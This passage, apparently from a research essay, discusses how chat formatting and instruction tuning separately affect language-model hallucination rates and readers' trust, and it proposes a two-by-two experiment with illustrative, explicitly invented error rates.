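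Participants could generally tell the true texts from the false ones, but they found the false ones more credible when presented as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an article. Since the forum post had a similar effect, the cause may be the conversational format rather than trust in AI. But forums also offer the reassurance of other people's experience, so the two formats could raise credibility for different reasons. The study used only two false texts, so it's hard to know how far the result extends to other health claims.

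Both studies gave every group the same information, so they measure the effect of presentation, not tuning. Tuning can add to this effect by changing the wording, since people rely much less on answers that express doubt. A base model's rambling output may make readers more wary than a clear, well-organized answer would.

A lower hallucination rate therefore needn't mean that users end up with fewer false beliefs. Suppose a base model makes 30 false claims and readers believe 40% of them, while its tuned version makes 20 and readers believe 60%. Readers end up with 12 false beliefs in both cases. Researchers would have to measure the error rate and readers' trust in the same study to find out whether this happens with real models.

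### Testing the weights and the format separately

A two-by-two test could show how much of a reduction in false answers comes from the tuned weights and how much from the chat format. Researchers would test the base and tuned weights on the same questions, presenting each question once as text to complete and once as a message in a conversation. The error rates in this example are invented:

| | Text to complete | Conversation |
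|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 50% | 44% |
| Tuned weights | 38% | 26% |

The tuned model's error rate in a conversation is 24 points lower than the base model's when completing text. If the researchers change the weights first, the weights account for 12 points and the format for 12. If they change the format first, the format accounts for 6 points and the weights for 18. Changing the format therefore lowers the error rate by 12 points for the tuned model but 6 for the base model, as one would expect if tuning taught the model to behave differently in conversations. Researchers who test both models in both formats can report this interaction instead of choosing one of the two splits.

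Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of weights and format, leaving out the base weights in a chat format. By their figures, tuning accounts for 13.1 of the 15.8 points of added calibration error and the chat template for 2.7. The split might have been different if they had added the template before the tuning. Their main test used multiple-choice questions, so it couldn't measure how often the models would decline to answer or make things up when answering in their own words.

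The missing combination is hard to test fairly because a base model may not have been trained on the special markers in a chat template, so a poor result could be due to the markers alone. Researchers could instead give both models the same conversation, written as an ordinary script between a person and a helpful assistant. URIAL, the prompt that gets base models to act as assistants, comes close to this. Researchers could then also test the tuned model with its official template to see whether the markers have an effect of their own.

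The format could matter a great deal for questions that a model can't answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a sport for Michael Batkin in plain text but declined to name one in a chat. To measure how common this is, researchers would have to count abstentions separately for each combination of model and format.

The four combinations still wouldn't show which part of the tuning mattered. To test Christiano's prediction on hallucination, researchers could tune three copies of one base model: one on single questions and answers, one on the same facts written as dialogues, and one on the dialogues followed by RLHF. They could test the effect of the interface without a new model by showing people the same answers on a static page and in a working chat window, then counting how many false claims people believed.
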